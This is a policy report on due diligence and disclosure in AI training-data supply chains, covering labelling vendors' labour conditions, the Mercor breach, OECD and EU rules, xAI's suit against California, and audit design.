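In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and other credentials. It was found and removed within hours, but programmers typically download the library millions of times a day. The AI startup Mercor confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026).

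Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Unconfirmed reports said the hackers had also obtained customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating, and that a class action covered more than 40,000 people.

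Each developer had presumably assessed Mercor separately, but the breach affected them all at once. A developer with a good index could have listed the batches and projects Mercor was handling in March to work out which data was at risk. The reports concern theft, but someone with the same access could have altered training examples instead, and the developer would then have needed the index to find every model trained on them.

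LiteLLM would not appear on a map based on contracts, because nobody has to sign a contract to use a free library. It would not be obvious from the training data either, because an attack on the library can expose a dataset that contains none of its code. A developer that wants to protect its data workers' personal details therefore has to ask a vendor about software as well as subcontractors.

The breach seems to have done Mercor limited commercial harm. Meta had still not returned by late July, but Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and the company was in talks about a $20 billion valuation, twice its valuation before the breach. A vendor can evidently survive losing one large customer when demand is growing this fast, which weakens the argument that 91% dependence gives any single developer much control.

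### The OECD's guidance for AI

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. It applies the six steps of the OECD's general guidance to AI companies, which it divides into three groups. Both documents are voluntary.

- Group 1 supplies inputs. It includes data annotation companies, digital labour platforms, people who compile datasets, contributors to open-source libraries, cloud companies and investors.
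- Group 2 designs, develops, deploys or operates AI systems, and can include companies that modify an existing model for their own purposes.
- Group 3 uses AI systems in its business, and includes banks, manufacturers and shops.

A company can belong to more than one group. Frontier developers are in Group 2, but a developer that labels its own data or rents out computers is also in Group 1. Scale AI and Mercor belong in Group 1, and so does LiteLLM, which would not appear on a list of paid suppliers. The guidance leaves the mining and manufacturing behind AI hardware to separate OECD publications.

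The grouping is useful for a map because it includes companies based on what they do, whether or not a contract exists. It is less helpful to a vendor deciding what to do next. In its practical examples of how to start looking for risks, the OECD tells Group 1 companies to identify the developers they supply and the systems those developers are building. That is sensible advice for a chip maker, but a labelling vendor's most obvious risks are among its own workers. The OECD expects the vendor to deal with those risks too, but most of the detailed examples are for Group 2.

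Companies are supposed to rank harms by severity and likelihood. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and how far anyone can restore them to their earlier situation. The guidance gives no formula for combining severity and likelihood. If one risk is unlikely but very severe and another is very likely but milder, the developer has to show that it monitors both and can respond to the one it considers more significant at the time. It should also be open about its reasons and make progress towards dated targets.

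One of the OECD's examples involves data labelling. Company Y is building a system to detect skin cancer and buys a dataset from Company B, whose workers label thousands of images, some of them graphic. Many of these workers report harm to their mental health, and Company B offers them no support. Company Y neither causes nor contributes to the harm, but is directly linked to it. If Company Y keeps buying from Company B and does nothing about the harm, it may come to contribute to it over time. Under the OECD's framework, it would then be expected to help provide a remedy, so a developer that learns of such conditions has a reason to act early.

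The guidance also asks developers to seek traceability when they obtain data from subcontractors. It defines traceability as keeping a record of where data, processes and code came from, and describes this as essential for auditing. The items it lists as worth documenting include data sources, collection methods and how the developer processed the data. It does not specify how many tiers of subcontractors the record should cover.

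OECD Watch, a network that represents civil society at the OECD, says the OECD's AI guidance fails to list the many human rights, labour and environmental harms of AI or to explain them with examples. It also objects that the guidance doesn't discuss governments as users, and possible misusers, of AI. TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers* makes a similar complaint on behalf of trade unions, which had expected concrete actions for dealing with risks to workers. The OECD says it took this "risk-agnostic" approach because a fixed list would go out of date.

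The critics have the stronger argument on labelling. Low pay and distressing material were known problems years before the guidance appeared, and they are likely to remain relevant for some time. The OECD could have told developers to ask about both while leaving the rest of the list open. But the criticism is easy to overstate, because the skin cancer example does address psychological harm, and OECD Watch itself values the six steps and recommends that campaigners use the guidance in complaints. Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes it as the only government-backed framework to cover the whole AI value chain. An online tool may supply some of the missing detail. According to AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), the OECD planned to launch the tool in mid-2026 and update it as research becomes available.

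### How much a developer may ask under Omnibus I

Unlike the OECD's guidance, the CSDDD will be binding, but since Omnibus I it limits the questions a company can ask its suppliers. In the scoping exercise, a company uses reasonably available information to find general areas of risk and does not have to identify particular suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *EU Sustainability Omnibus I*, the European Parliament wanted this stage to include indirect partners, while the Commission and the member states wanted to limit it to direct ones.

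A developer could do a fair amount of scoping without asking anyone. The directive requires companies to consider the sector, the country, how well local authorities enforce the law, and whether the supplier has due diligence duties of its own. The surveys of data workers in Kenya and the United States are public, and so are the lawsuits against Scale AI. A developer that paid for labels on descriptions of violence would struggle to argue that it saw no sign of risk.

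In the in-depth assessment that follows, the European Union lets companies ask partners only for necessary information. Under the recitals, each request should be targeted, reasonable and proportionate. If a partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, the company may ask only for what it cannot reasonably obtain by other means. When several partners could supply the same information, the company should, where reasonable, ask the one where harm is most likely.

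The 5,000-employee rule suits a small parts supplier better than a labelling vendor. A vendor can direct tens of thousands of people but have only a few hundred employees if the rest are contractors. The directive counts some people in non-standard employment when it determines whether a company is large enough to have duties, but it is less clear that a supervisor would count them the same way when deciding whether a partner is small enough for protection. A task platform with 40,000 contractors might therefore get protection lawmakers meant for smaller businesses.

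The rule may not hinder a determined developer much. The developer has to look elsewhere before asking a vendor about pay on a particular project, but vendors' non-disclosure agreements leave little to find, so it can truthfully say that it has no other way of finding out. A reluctant developer can use the same rule as an excuse to ask nothing, by citing a vendor's published code of conduct as an adequate source.

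Undeclared subcontractors are a bigger problem. A developer can't ask about a company it has never heard of, and nothing in the scoping exercise requires it to obtain a list. It can require vendors to name their subcontractors when they sign the contract, so that the names are in its own files. The limits on requests apply to the in-depth assessment, so they do not seem to prevent a developer from asking the same question for another purpose, such as security. After the Mercor breach, any developer would have good reason to ask which companies can see its unreleased projects.

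Omnibus I contains a second, better-known limit, which lets companies with up to 1,000 employees refuse to answer certain questions that a customer asks for its sustainability report. The recitals state that this limit does not affect due diligence, so a vendor could not rely on it to refuse due diligence questions about wages.

The directive also encourages companies to get information through industry initiatives, so that suppliers don't have to answer the same questions repeatedly. If five developers each buy from the same four vendors, they would need 20 separate reviews, but only four if they shared the results. The mining industry has tried a version of this sharing.

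### Smelters and their equivalents

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to companies that report to the American securities regulator and whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold. They have to investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups had been using mines to fund themselves. An EU regulation has imposed related duties on importers of the same metals since 2021. A phone maker is usually several companies removed from a mine and has no contract with it.

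The industry concentrated on smelters because there are only a few hundred of them, compared with thousands of mines and component makers. A smelter can also melt ore from many mines together, so it is the last place where anyone can readily check the ore's origin. Auditors examine where a smelter buys its ore, and phone makers ask their suppliers which smelters those suppliers use.

This made an impossible task manageable, but the results are not always reliable because smugglers can use false papers to bring ore to an audited smelter. For the first few years, the American rules let companies describe products as "DRC conflict undeterminable", and many companies still could not trace their metal.

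The law also hurt some of the people it was supposed to help. Many buyers avoided eastern Congo rather than investigate their suppliers there, and miners with no connection to armed groups lost income. The Congolese government suspended mining in the region for about six months around the same time, so the American law was not the only cause.

The OECD's guidance on AI generalises the idea of the smelter to "control points", where a company has unusual visibility or leverage, or where a product changes form. A few companies at such a point typically deal with many others and are, or soon will be, subject to regulation and audits. A buyer can check those companies' own due diligence instead of examining everyone behind them. The OECD gives chip makers, foundation models and very large online platforms as examples. It does not mention labelling vendors or dataset hosts, which are also worth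 considering.

| Possible checkpoint | Do many developers rely on it? | What can it see? |
|---|---|---|
| Large labelling vendor | Yes | Its own workers, and subcontractors if it keeps track of them |
| Dataset host, such as Hugging Face | Yes | Who uploaded a dataset and when, but not necessarily where it came from |
| Common Crawl | Yes | The address and date of each page, but not who wrote it or who has the right to copy it |
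| Frontier developer | Yes, for makers of derived models | The whole training history, if it kept records |

Vendors are the best candidates where labour is concerned. They know whom they pay, several frontier developers buy from the same ones, and an auditor could visit them. But they lack the second feature in the OECD's description, because no law yet requires regular audits of their working conditions. They would also be easier to bypass than smelters, because smelting tin requires a furnace, while a few people with laptops can set up as a labelling subcontractor in a week.

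A dataset host is more like a warehouse than a smelter. It could require uploaders to state where their data came from, and give every version a permanent identifier so that developers can cite exactly what they used. Such citations would have helped readers of the summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic, which mention Common Crawl without specifying a snapshot. But a host can't easily tell whether an uploader's statement is true.

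Training is the step in AI most like smelting, because it blends all the sources. The frontier developer does the training, so it is the smelter for anyone who builds on its model. This supports the OECD's choice of foundation models as control points and suggests that a law should put the heaviest record-keeping duty on the developer.

Checkpoints create a risk of data theft that mineral auditors had less reason to worry about. A vendor that keeps detailed records for five rival developers, or an industry body that pools their reviews, would be an attractive target. If Lapsus$ did take customers' project details from Mercor, it got them in one place because several customers had used the same vendor. Shared reviews should therefore include what a buyer needs to know about wages, hours and subcontractors but, wherever possible, leave out what the workers were labelling.

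### A worked example

Suppose the CSDDD covers a developer whose latest model depends on four labelling vendors, eleven subcontractors and 6,000 data workers. The developer doesn't know about one of the subcontractors. It also ran one web crawl, bought three licences, and used another company's paid model to generate a synthetic dataset.

| Source | What the developer's records show | Where the trail stops |
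|---|---|---|
| Vendor A | 900 doctors, lawyers and programmers, working under direct contracts | Whether they wrote the answers themselves |
| Vendor B | 2,400 people at six subcontractors, comparing chatbot answers | The subcontractors' payrolls |
| Vendor C | 1,900 people at four subcontractors, 300 of whom label descriptions of violence | The subcontractors' payrolls and any counselling |
| Vendor D | 450 people captioning images, with no subcontractors | A further 350 people at an undeclared subcontractor |
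| Web crawl | The address and date of each page | The authors and the people described |
| Licences | Contracts with a newspaper, a picture agency and a forum | The forum's members |
| Synthetic dataset | The model's version, the prompts and the dates | The other company's data and vendors |

The records name 18 companies: four vendors, ten subcontractors, three licensors and the provider of the paid model. A carmaker's list would be much longer. If each contract required vendors to name their subcontractors, one employee could probably compile the list of 18 in a few weeks.

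For its scoping exercise, the developer reads the contracts, invoices, published surveys and any complaints. It ranks the risk to the 300 people who label violent text near the top, because the harm can be grave and lasting and because other companies' workers have often reported it. Low pay at Vendor B's subcontractors could affect eight times as many people, but back pay can repair much of the damage. The crawl may contain private details about millions of people, most of whom will never suffer any consequences. The developer could defend putting either the violent text or the crawl first, if it explains why and still addresses the other.

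The 300 people work for one of Vendor C's subcontractors, which has far fewer than 5,000 employees. The developer finds no public information about the subcontractor, so it is allowed to ask for information. The directive points it towards the subcontractor, where harm is most likely. But the developer has no contract with the subcontractor, which may have promised Vendor C not to talk to customers. The developer will probably have to ask Vendor C to arrange access, since it pays Vendor C and has more influence over it than over the subcontractor.

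Vendor D's secret is in the invoices. In June, it charged for 128,000 hours of work. Divided among the 450 people on its list, that is

128,000 / 450 ≈ 284 hours each

or about nine and a half hours a day, every day of the month. At a normal 160 hours each, the work would take 800 people. If the other 350 had their own accounts on Vendor D's system, the developer could also find them by comparing the accounts with the list of names. If they shared the accounts of the 450, the hours would be the main clue.

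The calculation is less conclusive if Vendor D charges by the caption. Suppose it delivered 1.92 million captions in June. At four minutes each, they took 128,000 hours, which is again the work of 800 people. But if Vendor D says a caption takes two and a quarter minutes, the total falls to 72,000 hours, exactly 160 hours for each of the 450. The developer could detect the problem only if it had a reliable record of how long the task takes, perhaps from captioning a few hundred images itself.

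If Vendor D charged per caption and lied about the time spent, the developer could rely on Omnibus I's protection for companies that took appropriate measures. Its case would be much weaker if it had the hourly invoices in its own files, because they would surely count as "reasonably available".

Tracing the synthetic dataset leads to another company's supply chain. The provider's EU summary won't name its labelling vendors, and the provider may refuse to name them to a customer that is also a competitor. There is a fair chance the provider also uses Vendor A or Vendor B, since a few vendors serve most frontier developers. Even if it does, the developer could not tell whether the same people had worked on both models, or on what terms. The developer should record this gap rather than assume that conditions on its own project apply to the provider's.

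Finally, the developer has to decide what to do about Vendor D. Dropping it would remove an embarrassing entry from the map but might leave 800 people without work. More than a thousand of Sama's staff in Nairobi lost their work when Meta left. Under the amended directive, suspension is a last resort for harm that other measures have failed to end. Before suspending a supplier, a company has to consider whether doing so would cause manifestly more severe harm. If it goes ahead, it must give reasonable notice and limit the effects. The developer would do better to make Vendor D declare the subcontractor, add the 350 people to the list, and find out what they earn.

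## Deciding what to disclose and to whom

Once a developer has discovered that 350 people at an undeclared subcontractor write captions for its images, it has to decide who should know. A regulator would want the invoices that revealed Vendor D. The workers would probably rather know whose model they are working on and where they can complain. Publishing everything would expose payslips and trade secrets, but telling only the regulator would leave the workers no better informed.

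### The public, regulators and affected people

The public, including customers, journalists, researchers and investors, needs facts that make it possible to compare developers and notice changes from year to year. Examples are the names of the labelling vendors, the number of people doing each kind of work, the lowest pay, the origin of the data, and the problems the developer found. The public rarely needs records about individuals.

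Regulators and auditors must be able to check whether the public account is true. To do this, they need access to payrolls, contracts, the full index of data batches and the history of fine-tuning runs. Nearly all of these records can stay confidential, because only people who can check them need to see them.

Affected people, from data workers to users, usually have narrower questions. A labeller may want to know which developer is behind a project and what pay it agreed with the vendor, and an illustrator may want to know whether her drawings are in a dataset. A public summary is too coarse to answer these questions, so they need a way to ask. But a labeller who has to prove where she works reveals that she is making enquiries, which can be risky, so a union or another representative should be able to ask on her behalf.

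### Statements, supplier lists and the right to ask

The CSDDD relies on a public statement. In a passage that Johnston quotes, it requires companies to "report on the matters covered by this Directive" on their websites every year. The 2024 text left the detailed contents to the Commission and exempted companies that already report under the EU's sustainability reporting rules. A developer could comply by writing that it had found excessive hours at a labelling supplier and agreed a plan to reduce them. Readers would learn something about the developer's process, but the supplier's own staff might not realise that the statement was about them. Germany wants less disclosure than this and plans to end the reports that its own Act requires.

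The clothing industry has gone further in naming suppliers. Nike published a list of its factories in 2005, and many large brands have since done the same. Under the Transparency Pledge, a standard that unions and human rights groups wrote, a brand publishes each factory's name, address, parent company, type of product and approximate number of workers. The list does not cover pay or conditions, but a union organiser who finds a locked fire exit can look up which brands to call. After Rana Plaza collapsed, campaigners had to search the rubble for clothing labels to identify the brands that used its factories. Labelled data does not show which company ordered it, and non-disclosure agreements often stop workers from naming a customer, so supplier lists could be even more useful in AI than in clothing.

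Anyone, including a competitor, can request information from a company under Norway's Transparency Act. The company must answer in writing within three weeks, or two months if the request is disproportionately burdensome, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Transparency Act*. It can withhold business secrets, but not information about actual harm to fundamental human rights that it already knows about. A law on AI training could usefully copy this disclosure rule, but should probably not copy the Act's size thresholds. For a foreign company, only activity in Norway counts towards them, according to the Norwegian Consumer Authority's *The Transparency Act*, so a huge developer with a small office in Oslo could fall below them.

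People seem to use the right rarely. The Consumer Authority, which supervises the Act, received 17 complaints in the law's first year and had processed two, according to Schjødt's *The Norwegian Consumer Authority announces increased monitoring of enterprises' compliance*. Lawmakers had estimated that the Act would cover about 9,000 companies, so that is about one complaint for every 530. Complaints are an imperfect measure of requests, because people who get a good answer have no reason to complain. But Norway's Ministry of Children and Families (2025) found in its evaluation of the Act, *Evaluering av åpenhetsloven*, that few consumers knew much about it. Companies told the evaluators that they had become more systematic about due diligence but were spending more time on reports and questionnaires. Many of the questionnaires probably come from business customers doing their own due diligence.

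The evidence on how companies answer is mixed. The law firm Wikborg Rein describes a retailer that failed to answer two requests on time and paid a penalty of 450,000 kroner, or 0.2% of its turnover. Schjødt's *The Norwegian Consumer Authority publishes findings* reports that when the Consumer Authority checked 500 randomly chosen companies, a considerable number had not published the annual account that the Act requires. Without that account, it is hard to know what to ask. A data worker in Nairobi would also not know which company to write to, so a right to ask would work much better alongside a public list of vendors.

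### The case for secrecy

Developers have reasonable grounds for keeping some of this information to themselves. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in xAI's suit against California's AB 2013, presents their case most fully. xAI argues that much of the difference between models comes from data that one developer has and others lack. In its example of legal text, many developers would think of the courts' own websites, but fewer might use Justia, a free legal website, and a developer that assembled briefs on common legal questions would have something unique. If a developer disclosed such sources, competitors would collect the same data.

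The company says the same of the size of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them, which show what it believes improves a model. It also points out that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. This is convincing for data mixtures. A rival might need many expensive training runs to work out what ratio of computer code to ordinary prose to use, and publishing the ratio would let it skip them.

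Vendor lists can reveal strategy too. A new contract with a company that recruits doctors suggests a medical product, and a competitor could try to hire the same doctors. This concern applies less to the largest vendors, whose customers overlap and are often already public knowledge.

Disclosure also creates real security risks, though they are easy to overstate. An attacker could use a list of the most heavily used websites to decide where to plant poisoned pages, and a gang like Lapsus$ could use a list of vendors to choose whom to hack. But anyone can guess that a frontier developer uses Common Crawl, and the Mercor breach came through a software library that thousands of companies used, so the hackers didn't need a published list of vendors.

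### xAI's suit against California

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and published a general disclosure the next day. It makes three constitutional arguments. The first is that trade secrets are property, and that a state which forces a company to publish them takes that property without compensation. The second is that the law compels xAI to speak, so it should have to pass strict scrutiny, the test under which a state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. xAI says customers care how well a model performs, and only competitors could use details of its datasets. Its third argument is that the law is too vague, because it defines neither "dataset" nor how general a "high-level summary" may be.

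PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March to suspend the law. He found xAI's trade-secret claim too abstract. The company had argued that developers' datasets differ in important ways, but had not alleged that its own were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He was also unpersuaded that the law was vague, since xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

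xAI's speech argument came closest to succeeding. Bernal decided the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and go no further than necessary. He thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but an injunction requires showing that success is likely.

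The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. AB 2013 remains in force while the appeal is pending. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will stay open whoever wins.

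CAIDP objects that xAI is claiming other people's personal data and copyrighted works as its own secrets, but this doesn't answer xAI's point that a selection can be secret even when the items in it are not. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, gives a better reply in its amicus brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The Institute argues that courts should be more lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

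### Disclosing facts about suppliers

A ruling on climate reporting may matter more for a due diligence law. Stempel (2026) reports in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* that on 9 November three Ninth Circuit judges allowed California to make large companies disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But the judges blocked a requirement to disclose "Scope 3" emissions, which come from suppliers, customers and others that the company does not control.

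According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court treated a company's report on its own emissions as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, but it applied strict scrutiny to a report on other companies' conduct because it decided that this was not commercial speech. To report Scope 3 emissions, a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the burden. The ruling is preliminary, and both sides can still present more evidence.

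By this reasoning, a subcontractor's wages in Nairobi look a lot like Scope 3 emissions. California could argue that payroll figures are exact, whereas many emissions figures are estimates, but it would still have to satisfy the stricter test. It would face less legal risk if it asked for facts about the developer's own contracts, such as the vendor's name, the hourly price, the deadline and any guaranteed minimum wage. A developer that pays a vendor $12.50 an hour and requires it to pay workers at least $6 could report both figures without asking the vendor.

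The judges also faulted California for producing no evidence that Scope 3 reports would reduce emissions, so a drafter would want evidence that disclosure improves working conditions. Norway's evaluation would help, because it credits the country's Act with several concrete improvements for workers and vulnerable groups. However, this finding comes from the part on companies' own experiences. A drafter would also be wise to write the supplier provisions so that the rest of the law can stand without them, because a lower court now has to decide whether California's emissions law can survive the loss of Scope 3. The EU can require reports on suppliers without regard to the First Amendment.

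### Protecting secrets

A developer can protect some secrets by publishing totals or ranges. This works well for the size of datasets but badly for pay. Suppose that, in the worked example, the 900 doctors, lawyers and programmers earn $80 an hour, the other 5,100 people earn $3, and everyone works the same hours. The average is

(900 × 80 + 5,100 × 3) / 6,000 = $14.55

which sounds tolerable in many countries but is nearly five times what most of the workers earn. A useful disclosure would give the lowest and median pay for each kind of work in each country.

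Delayed disclosure protects plans that become less sensitive with time. In the United States, large investment managers publish their shareholdings up to 45 days after the end of each quarter, when rivals have less chance to copy their trades. A developer could name its vendors six months after it releases a model. But a labeller who is missing wages in March can't wait until December for the list, so the regulator and workers' representatives would need it sooner.

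Confidential filing can protect information indefinitely. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a company that makes a drug ingredient file its manufacturing details with the agency. A drug maker that buys the ingredient can refer to the file in its own application without seeing it. A similar arrangement would suit the synthetic dataset in the worked example. The company that sold it may not want to tell a competitor which labelling vendors it uses, but it could tell a regulator.

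Confidential filing may also be easier to defend in an American court. Bernal said laws that make a company inform the public usually have to pass strict scrutiny unless they regulate commercial speech, and contrasted them with laws that make it report to the government. Filing with an agency would probably not be enough if the agency published the results. California's emissions reports go to a state board, and this did not save the Scope 3 requirement.

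Precedents from other industries support both sides on trade secrets. xAI relies on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticides, in which the US Supreme Court recognised trade secrets as property. But the court held that a pesticide maker had no claim over data it submitted knowing the government might disclose them, since it received permission to sell its product in return. It did have a claim over data it submitted under an explicit promise of confidentiality. That suggests California has a stronger case for models released after it passed AB 2013 in 2024 than for the older models the law also covers, which date back to 2022. xAI could reply that California gives it no such permission in return for disclosure. It also cites *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court in 2002 blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette makers' ingredient lists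 public.

Food labels list ingredients in order of weight but do not give the recipe, and most food companies have stayed in business under this compromise. A training-data law could similarly require developers to name their sources publicly and disclose the proportions only to a regulator.

### What the largest developers publish about suppliers

In 2025, Johnston found annual supply chain reports from Microsoft and Google. Johnston found only a supplier code from OpenAI that did not say which suppliers it covered, and nothing comparable from Anthropic.

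The training-data summaries that OpenAI and Anthropic have published since then narrow the gap only slightly. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's Californian summary lists "human trainers" among its sources. Like the EU summaries, it shows that people helped to train the models but not who employed them. The established companies are not obviously more open about labelling, as Google's refusal to answer SOMO showed. A long general report on suppliers can still leave out the ones that matter most for training.

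### A one-page disclosure

The table shows what the developer in the worked example might disclose. "Confidential" means that only the regulator and approved auditors can see an entry. Anyone can ask for the entries marked "on request", and the developer has to answer within three weeks.

| Field | Entry | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling vendors | Names of Vendors A, B, C and D | Public, six months after release |
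| Employers | Whether a named company is one of the vendors or eleven subcontractors | On request |
| People and work | 900 experts; 2,400 people comparing answers; 1,900 labellers, including 300 who label descriptions of violence; 800 people captioning images | Public |
| Pay | Lowest and median hourly pay, by type of work and country | Public |
| Payrolls and invoices | Full records, including Vendor D's hours for June | Confidential |
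| Distressing material | Daily limits and counselling for the 300 people | Public |
| Problems found | One vendor used an undeclared subcontractor for 350 people and has now declared it | Public |
| Web crawl | Crawler's name, dates and most heavily used websites | Public |
| Licensed data | Names of the newspaper, picture agency and forum | Public |
| Individual works and posts | Whether a particular page, picture or post was collected, and when | On request |
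| Licence terms | Prices and conditions | Confidential |
| Synthetic data | Name of the provider and version of its model | Public |
| Provider's labelling vendors | Unknown to the developer; the provider files them separately | Confidential |
| Mixture and fine-tuning | Share of each source, filters, settings and starting models | Confidential |

The entry on employers is a compromise between publishing a full list of suppliers, as a clothing brand might, and complete secrecy. A labeller or her union can name her employer and get a yes or no without waiting six months. A competitor could use the same right, but it would have to guess each subcontractor's name and still wouldn't learn what the subcontractor was working on.

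In the United States, the pay entry is the most likely to end up in court, because it concerns other companies' conduct. If a court blocked it, the developer could publish the minimum pay that its contracts guarantee and give the actual wages to the regulator. If the mixture were kept confidential, independent researchers studying why a model misbehaves would have to rely on the regulator or on the developer's goodwill.

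### Why "data from third parties" is not enough

A developer could replace most of this table with the phrase "data from third parties", which would be close to current practice. Popular AI reports that xAI's Californian summary lists third-party material as one of several broad groups. In the worked example, the phrase would cover the newspaper's archive, the violent text labelled by 300 people and the output of a competitor's model without distinguishing between them. It would also remain accurate if the developer replaced Vendor C next year with a vendor that paid half as much.

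The phrase "third-party material" also makes it harder for people to use a right to ask about training data. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's model Grok was trained on one of her drawings. If a summary names a picture agency and gives dates, she can check whether she had sold work to that agency by then, but she can't do this if the summary lists only "third-party material".

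Precise entries let outsiders correct mistakes. Before the developer examined Vendor D's invoices, it knew of only ten subcontractors and would have listed only those, in good faith. One of the 350 people captioning images could have asked whether her employer was on the list, learned that it was missing, and told the developer or the regulator months before anyone added up the hours.

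## Auditing vendors and checking training records

An auditor confirming the disclosure in the worked example would need to check how the vendors treat people and, separately, whether the developer's records match what it trained on. A good result on one check would not be evidence about the other. The first could include checking whether the 300 people who label descriptions of violence get counselling, which a labour inspector could do without knowing how a model learns. An engineer could check the records without speaking to any data workers.

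### What factory auditors miss

On 20 August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. Social Accountability International, which sets the standard, gives this date in its *Q & A* (2012). Three weeks later, on 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 people.

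*Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012) reports that the certificate covered nine areas, including health and safety. Yet the auditor had overlooked the need for a working fire alarm and adequate emergency exits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. A worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days when auditors came. RINA, which had left the inspection to a subcontractor, later refused to sign a mediation agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required RINA to improve its audits.

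A labelling vendor could stage a visit just as easily, by lowering its targets for a week and bringing in a counsellor. One disaster can't show how often this happens, but *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives broader evidence on when auditors report fewer violations, drawn from nearly 17,000 supplier audits. They reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when the team was all male, when it had less training or experience, and when an auditor had inspected the factory before. These are correlations, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways.

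Even well-trained auditors miss some violations. Claeson (2024), in *Mandatory Human Rights Due Diligence*, argues that social audits mainly catch what auditors can see on the shop floor or read in the files, such as excessive hours. He says they rarely uncover discrimination, forced labour or the punishment of union members, because workers fear reprisals and auditors who stay only a few days cannot earn their trust. Claeson runs Electronics Watch, a labour rights group, and is arguing for a larger role for unions. But the Ali Enterprises case suggests that he overestimates what auditors catch, since they missed even an easily visible problem, the building's shortage of exits.

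### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories with high pollution potential had to hire a certified auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors could lose their certificates for false reports and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Even so, both auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), less than the cost of taking the measurements.

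All 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat entered the two-year experiment. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000.
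- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

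Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from better auditors joining the scheme. The experiment can't show which of the four changes contributed most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The regulator was also unusually willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report. Honest reports on labelling vendors would probably achieve less if nobody acted on them.

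A regulator could copy most of this design. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on data work, the regulator would pick an auditor at random for each vendor, and a separate team would repeat a fifth of the checks. Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but a second interview probably won't reveal what a worker was too frightened to tell the first auditor. The closest equivalents to chimney readings are bank transfers and the time logs on a vendor's platform, which a second auditor can compare with the first auditor's figures.

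### Auditing people who work online

Auditors can't inspect a task platform as they would a factory, because its workers log in from home, often in several countries, and may never have met a manager or each other. If the vendor chooses whom to interview, it can choose satisfied workers. The auditor therefore needs the full list of accounts, a way to contact workers outside the platform, and a written release from any non-disclosure agreements. Local groups, such as the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, could help the auditor reach workers who have no reason to trust someone they don't know.

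In one respect, auditing a platform is easier than auditing a factory. Its software records when people worked and what they earned, perhaps for years, so a vendor can't tidy up for a single day as Ali Enterprises apparently did. But the logs cover only the time that the vendor decided to measure. Suppose a worker completes 60 tasks at 10 cents each in two hours. The log shows $6, or $3 an hour. If she also waited an hour for tasks and spent half an hour on an unpaid qualification test, and the vendor rejected ten of her answers, she really earned

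(60 − 10) × $0.10 / 3.5 hours = $1.43 an hour

Her employer's records could be accurate in every line and still make her pay look twice as high as it was. An auditor would have to ask her about the missing time, or look for gaps between when she logged in and when she received a task.

Because people can share accounts, an auditor who samples accounts also has to ask who uses them. The law must set a pay standard where no minimum wage applies.

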